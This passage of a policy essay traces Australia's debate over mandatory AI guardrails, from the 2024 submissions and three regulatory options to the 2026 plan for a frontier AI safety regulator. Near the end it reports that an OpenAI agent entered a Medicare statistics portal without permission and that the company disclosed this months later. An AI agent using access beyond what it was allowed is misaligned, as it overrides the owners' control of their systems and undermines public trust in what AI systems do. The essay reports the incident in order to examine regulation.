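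A company cannot write such a sentence if it does not know how its system reached a result. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission on the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) asked the government to name explainability among the central principles of the guardrails. That might encourage developers to choose systems whose decisions people can explain.

CHOICE asked for explicit guidelines on when to suspend or shut down a system. The department had mentioned that some risks might be severe enough for an organisation to reconsider using a system. CHOICE wanted organisations to justify keeping a high-risk system running, even if it met the minimum requirements.

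### What compliance would cost

The AIIA warned of a "significant compliance burden" and mentioned legal help, extensive documentation and outside verification. The department conceded that record keeping could be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized businesses. The claim that compliance would be expensive was plausible, but neither body estimated the burden in dollars, staff or hours.

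Estimating the cost properly would mean multiplying the number of high-risk systems by the cost of assessing and documenting each one, then subtracting what organisations would have spent anyway. Nobody could know the number of high-risk systems until the definition was settled. The amount to subtract could be large for a company that already tests its software carefully or complies with EU law, and the department expected organisations to build the guardrails into existing processes where they could. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, wanted the government to define its objectives for each sector before imposing any guardrails. Without those objectives, it would be hard to judge whether a given cost was worth paying.

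A fixed cost would weigh most heavily on small firms. If an assessment cost a hypothetical $50,000 whatever the size of the company, that would be 5 per cent of a year's revenue for a firm that earns $1 million, but 0.005 per cent for one that earns $1 billion. The department suggested letting smaller firms keep less detailed records, as the EU does. The AIIA wanted compliance requirements to start light and increase as a firm grew, along with public funding for testing and audits, legal assistance or tax relief.

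But a firm's size is a poor guide to the harm its products can do. A company of ten people could supply rostering software to every supermarket in the country. Subsidies and simpler paperwork would help that company without excusing it from testing, as lighter duties might.

The AIIA also proposed regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with relaxed rules. It noted that the EU's AI Act, as it then stood, required every member state to have one running by August 2026. Its other example, Singapore's AI Verify, is mainly a toolkit for testing AI rather than a relaxation of legal duties. Officials could use a sandbox to find where the guardrails fitted badly before they applied to everyone. But people in the trial would bear some of the risk. If the supermarket tried unassessed software in ten stores, parents there could lose shifts. The AIIA did not specify which duties would continue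 during a trial, but offering a quick way to challenge a roster would be an obvious one to keep.

Business and government agreed on aligning the guardrails with foreign rules. The AIIA wanted conformity assessments to match those of the EU and Canada, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and an American risk management framework. AusPayNet (2024), the payments industry body, also welcomed the government's broad alignment with emerging approaches. Alignment could save exporters from proving the same thing twice, but only if the certificates covered the same requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could meet it and still sell software that treats carers badly. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, leaving one fewer set of rules to match.

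The Australian Academy of Science considered mandatory guardrails urgent but asked the government to avoid "unnecessary and disproportionate burdens" on research and development. It gave no figures for these burdens and did not ask for an exemption like the EU's for AI built solely for scientific research. Without one, a university team that trained a general-purpose model for an experiment might count as a developer of high-risk AI and have to manage risks and keep records, even if it never released the model.

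Some of these costs come from applying the same duties to very different systems. Good Ancestors opposed a single set of duties for all AI, but wrote in *Mandatory Guardrails* that a duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at leading AI laboratories. Other duties clearly don't suit every system. A complaints process, for example, helps a supermarket employee but does little to stop someone using a powerful model to design a weapon.

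The department had anticipated some of this. The ten guardrails had the same headings for everyone, but the work required under them varied. Only developers of general-purpose models would have to conduct adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously. Those training the most powerful models would also have to tell the government they were doing so. The department asked respondents how to adapt the guardrails further for different general-purpose models.

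### Prevention and trust

The Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to the Liberal Party, rejected the preventative approach altogether in *MRC Submission* (2024). It predicted that the approach would "crush innovation" and compared it to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. The centre preferred to coordinate existing regulators and apply laws that do not single out a technology. Its summary of the submission cited no study or example of preventative rules stifling innovation.

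The comparison is poor because the guardrails would allow companies to sell high-risk AI once they had met certain conditions. Governments treat cars similarly, setting safety standards for brakes and seat belts before sale and also punishing speeding. The centre made a stronger objection that developers of general-purpose models would have to address risks in "all foreseeable use cases by their clients". That could mean thousands of uses, and the department did not explain how far a developer would have to look.

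The department expected regulation to help innovation by raising public trust in AI. This would work only if the rules increased trust and that trust led people to use AI more. The department cited a University of Queensland survey to support its claim that Australians expect the government to make AI safe. CHOICE found that 78 per cent of respondents thought businesses should have to ensure their AI was fair and safe before release. Both surveys are evidence of demand for regulation, but neither shows that people or businesses adopt more AI once it is regulated. Comparing similar countries before and after such a law would give better evidence, but in October 2024 the EU's law was too new for that comparison.

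The Human Technology Institute and e61, an economic research institute, argue in *AI, productivity and regulatory certainty* that unclear regulation delays AI adoption by giving firms less reason to invest in the data, infrastructure and changes it requires. This is a reason to settle the rules, but lenient rules can be as clear as strict ones.

ACCAN (2024), which represents phone and internet users, and CHOICE both supported preventative duties. The department's better argument for these duties, which does not depend on adoption, is that remedies often come only after long and expensive litigation, and by then an AI system may have harmed many people. A parent who loses a few shifts because of a supermarket chain's rostering software is unlikely to sue, so a right to compensation would give the chain little reason to test the software before using it.

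## One AI Act or changes to existing laws

The department's three options contained the same ten guardrails but differed in who would enforce them, whether they would apply to developers, and how soon they would become binding.

Suppose a small Australian software company sells a model that scores people on how reliable they seem from their documents. A bank uses it to assess loan applications, and a recruitment agency uses it to rank job applicants. The model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage in both settings.

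### One model under three options

Under Option 1, each government agency would review its own laws and add whichever guardrails were missing. One might add testing and record-keeping duties to consumer credit law, which ASIC enforces, and the bank would then have to comply. The recruitment agency would have no new duties until workplace or anti-discrimination law also changed, and that law might define AI or testing differently. The department warned in its proposals paper that some regulators might not pursue reform because they had other priorities or lacked money or technical skill.

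The software company might escape duties under both credit and workplace law, since it neither lends money nor recruits anyone. The department wrote that Option 1 could impose checks before release only in fields where existing law already allowed them, such as medical devices. That is a little overstated, because Parliament can widen a law when it amends it. But widening both credit and workplace law to cover software developers would mean repeating parts of an AI Act in each law.

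Option 2 would begin with a framework law that defined high-risk AI and the guardrails for the whole economy. Its provisions would bind nobody until another law referred to them. Australia's Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 already works this way. It contains standard powers to monitor, investigate and enforce, which a regulator can use only if its own legislation adopts them.

If Parliament amended credit law to adopt the AI framework, ASIC could enforce the guardrails against the bank, using the penalties in credit law. The recruitment agency would still be free to ignore them until Parliament passed a second amendment. A regulator could refer to the framework in its guidance, but guidance is not binding. The main advantage over Option 1 is that "testing" would mean the same thing in lending and in hiring, so the software company could prepare one set of documents for both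 customers, though it might still have no legal duty to prepare any.

Under Option 3, an AI Act would bind all three companies directly. The software company would have to test the model before selling it, and a single regulator could make that company fix the fault in the model, instead of two regulators pursuing its customers separately. The department said the AI regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers.

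### The case for an AI Act

The Australian Human Rights Commission supported Option 3, an AI Act, because it wanted consistent rules for AI. MEAA, the consumer groups ACCAN and CHOICE, the Australian Academy of Science, Per Capita and the University of Sydney also preferred an Act. Swan reported that media companies, human rights organisations and many academic institutions were in favour too. Some businesses and some of their critics therefore both wanted an Act, including publishers and the journalists' union.

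MEAA argued that only an economy-wide Act would deliver safe and responsible AI. It wanted simple, enforceable rules that fitted with workplace, copyright and privacy laws. That fit matters for creative workers because one generative model can affect a journalist's copyright, job and personal information, which different laws protect.

CHOICE's request for a regulator with civil and criminal penalties also suits Option 3 best. Under the other options, penalties would depend on which law Parliament had amended, so the bank and the recruitment agency could face very different fines for failing to monitor the same model.

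The Human Rights Commission supported an AI Act but called it "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" to the most pressing problems. It wanted the government to keep fixing urgent harms while drafting the Act, as the government had done with sexual deepfakes. It also asked for a clear timetable. The Commission had made 38 recommendations on technology and human rights in 2021, and three years later the government had not carried out most of them.

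One of those recommendations was for an AI Commissioner, an independent office created by law. The Human Rights Commission thought a regulator that only monitored and enforced would be too limited, because businesses and agencies were adopting AI without understanding the risks or the rules to come. A commissioner would give expert advice, educate the public and help existing regulators build their skills. The submission did not specify whether this office would replace the AI regulator in Option 3 or work beside it.

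### The case against

The Tech Council opposed both an overarching Act and a single AI regulator. It told the government that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly", and would concentrate expertise in one place while discouraging other agencies from developing their own. Other agencies would still need their own expertise whoever enforced the Act, as ASIC would to understand credit models. But the AI Commissioner was meant to address this problem, and the department expected a specialist regulator to share what it learned.

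The department accepted that setting up a regulator would take time and resources. It also thought that changing existing laws (Option 1) might take longer to cover the whole economy, because each agency would have to find the gaps in its own laws and then get amendments through Parliament. A fair comparison of costs would include training staff at every regulator that had to enforce the guardrails, but the Tech Council's published remarks don't include an estimate of this.

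Atlassian and the four big banks also opposed a standalone Act, according to Swan. Banks already have many legal duties that affect how they use AI, so a badly designed Act could give them two sets of rules for the same loan decision. The AIIA worried that an Act could override existing laws, including the new deepfake offences, as well as planned privacy reforms on automated decisions.

To address this, the department reasonably proposed carve-outs, under which a sector's own law would take precedence if it met or exceeded the standard in the AI Act. Canada's bill, the model for Option 3, excluded AI in medical devices for this reason. The bank in the example could answer to ASIC alone for its lending if credit law contained equivalent duties, but the AI Act would apply if it also used the model to hire staff. Agencies would still have to agree on what counted as equivalent, and the banks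 would have an interest in a generous reading.

Some of the AIIA's other objections were to European law. It argued that the EU's definition of AI was loose enough to cover Excel's SUM function, but the EU's Act is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Australia would need a definition of AI under Option 2 as well. The AIIA also argued that new EU product liability rules would make lawsuits easier to win, but the department had not proposed to change product liability under any option.

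The AIIA wanted a narrow version of Option 2, with broad principles in the framework and the detail left to technical standards. It warned against expanding the scope so far that Option 2 became Option 3 in practice. Yet it also asked the government to "enact an effective regulatory body or mechanism" that would balance innovation with consumer safety. The department's Option 2 had no new body because existing regulators would enforce the rules. A coordinating office might have satisfied the AIIA, but if it wanted a body with its own powers, its position was closer to Option 3 than it acknowledged.

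The Productivity Commission preferred to proceed in steps. The government would first establish that AI made a harm more likely or more serious, then check whether existing law covered it and whether better enforcement would be enough. If not, the government would amend existing law, and it would pass a new law specific to AI only as a last resort. In the recruitment agency's case, the government could stop early, since indirect sex discrimination is already unlawful. But stricter enforcement would not remove the difficulty of proof that the Human Rights Commission had pointed out, so the government would have to go at least as far as amending existing law to require someone to test the model or explain its scores.

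The Law Council of Australia was between the two camps. It thought mandatory guardrails across the whole supply chain could be effective, but did not want a comprehensive AI Act "at this early stage". It saw merit in limiting AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose AI until there was enough evidence for a fuller review. These aims were hard to reconcile under the department's options, because only Option 3 was sure to reach developers. A short Act covering only developers would have come closer to what the Law Council wanted. The government arrived at something like it two years later.

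### How the government dropped the Act

In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence sided with supporters of Option 3 and recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI, in line with that option. It wanted principles supplemented by a list of high-risk uses that explicitly included general-purpose models. The recommendation did not bind the government, which had not introduced a bill by the May 2025 election.

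Labor won the election, but Husic lost his place in the ministry when the party's factions divided up the positions. Tim Ayres replaced him as industry minister. Husic kept arguing for an economy-wide AI Act from the backbench, but his removal left the proposal without its main advocate in cabinet. He had never publicly committed the government to Option 3 as minister, however, and the Act might have failed even if he had stayed.

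The Productivity Commission repeated its advice more forcefully in August 2025, when its interim report *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* recommended that the government pause work on mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing laws. The Commission said guardrails would be justified only if existing frameworks could not deal with a harm and a rule that applied to all technologies was impossible.

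The government largely followed this course. In November 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute. According to Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities and share information about risks. The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that Microsoft and the ACTU welcomed it. Both sides could easily support the institute because it could advise on regulation without penalising anyone.

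The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. In the section *Keep Australians safe*, the department made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for dealing with its harms, and promised targeted new laws "where needed". Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* later described this as dumping the plan for an AI Act and relying on existing laws and voluntary standards. The result was weaker than Option 1, which would have put the guardrails into existing laws, because regulators kept their responsibilities but none of the ten guardrails became binding.

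### The return of a regulator

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he, Ayres and Charlton announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that would build on the government's existing expectations of data centres. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The industry department, which had written the guardrails, would no longer lead the work.

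A week later, several ministers issued a separate list of safety priorities: a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, AI safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for automated decisions by government (Fraser 2026). These measures address AI field by field, much as Option 1 would have done. Fraser welcomed the renewed activity with reservations. An article from the ADM+S Centre, an academic centre that studies automated decision-making, described the standards and the new office as a good starting point but called for much more work on deepfakes, propaganda and unsafe health apps.

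On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, entered a Medicare statistics portal without permission. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that OpenAI told the government only in September, in an email to a generic public inbox. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

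On 10 November Albanese announced that the AI standards legislation would include mandatory safety and security duties and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. By So's account, AI companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
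- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond to changes in standards as the technology develops.

The duties would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated current models. The AI Safety Institute, which began with an advisory role, would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

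| | Proposals of 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies |
| Main requirements | Testing, data quality, human control, transparency, complaints and records | Security, risk management, incident reports, independent assessment and published frameworks |
| Who assesses compliance or safety | Left open: developer, outside firm or government | AI Safety Institute assesses models |
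| Who enforces | Existing regulators under Options 1 and 2, an AI regulator under Option 3 | A dedicated AI safety regulator |
| Penalties | Left open | "Significant" financial penalties, with no amounts announced |

The 2026 plan has the legal form of Option 3, with its own duties and regulator, but covers far fewer organisations. It is stricter about assessment and incident reporting. A government body would assess models, whereas the 2024 proposals left open whether developers could assess themselves. Companies would also have to notify the government quickly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with what the developer intended. The 2024 proposals directed deployers to report incidents to the developer.

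It would do little about the model that penalises gaps in employment. The small software company is not a frontier developer, and neither the bank nor the recruitment agency develops models. If the product ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have duties, but the government has not said whether the "major risks" OpenAI must reduce include unfair loan and hiring decisions. The six duties also don't include guardrail 7's right to challenge a result. The applicant would depend on existing laws and whatever resulted from the July priorities.

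### Reactions to the 2026 plan

In *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, the ACTU congratulated Albanese and noted that unions had been asking for legislated protections and a regulator since 2024. It said the Medicare breach showed that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. It added that Qantas had announced 850 job cuts the same day as it increased its use of AI. The six duties would not have affected that decision, because Qantas uses AI but is not a frontier developer.

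The ACTU had asked for something broader. Its secretary, Donnelly, had called for a licensing regime in September in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (Donnelly, 2026). *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reported that four days before the announcement, Donnelly told a parliamentary committee that workplace rules did not adequately protect employees from job losses, surveillance or the use of their work to train AI. She wanted a regulator to oversee how employers use AI, a proposal closer to the 2024 guardrails than to the November plan.

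OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, who ran the Australian Academy of Science when it supported an AI Act in 2024 and now heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the standards would improve security. But she said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI, and that copyright licensing was the first barrier to training models there. Her position conflicts with that of the creative workers who had also backed an Act, since they want companies to pay for the work used in training. The same legislation is supposed to contain copyright protections, so Parliament may have to settle the standards and copyright together.

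The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. The AIIA had made a similar point about private auditors in 2024. Giving the work to a government institute avoids relying on unregulated private auditors, but the institute still has to compete with AI companies for staff. The institute's general manager was appointed shortly before Fraser wrote in July.

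The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the breach. One was to consider making it an offence for a company to develop an AI model that engages in harmful conduct without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It was unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to escape responsibility by arguing that a person did not know what the computer was doing.

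The government announced the plan without setting a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). On 20 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned.
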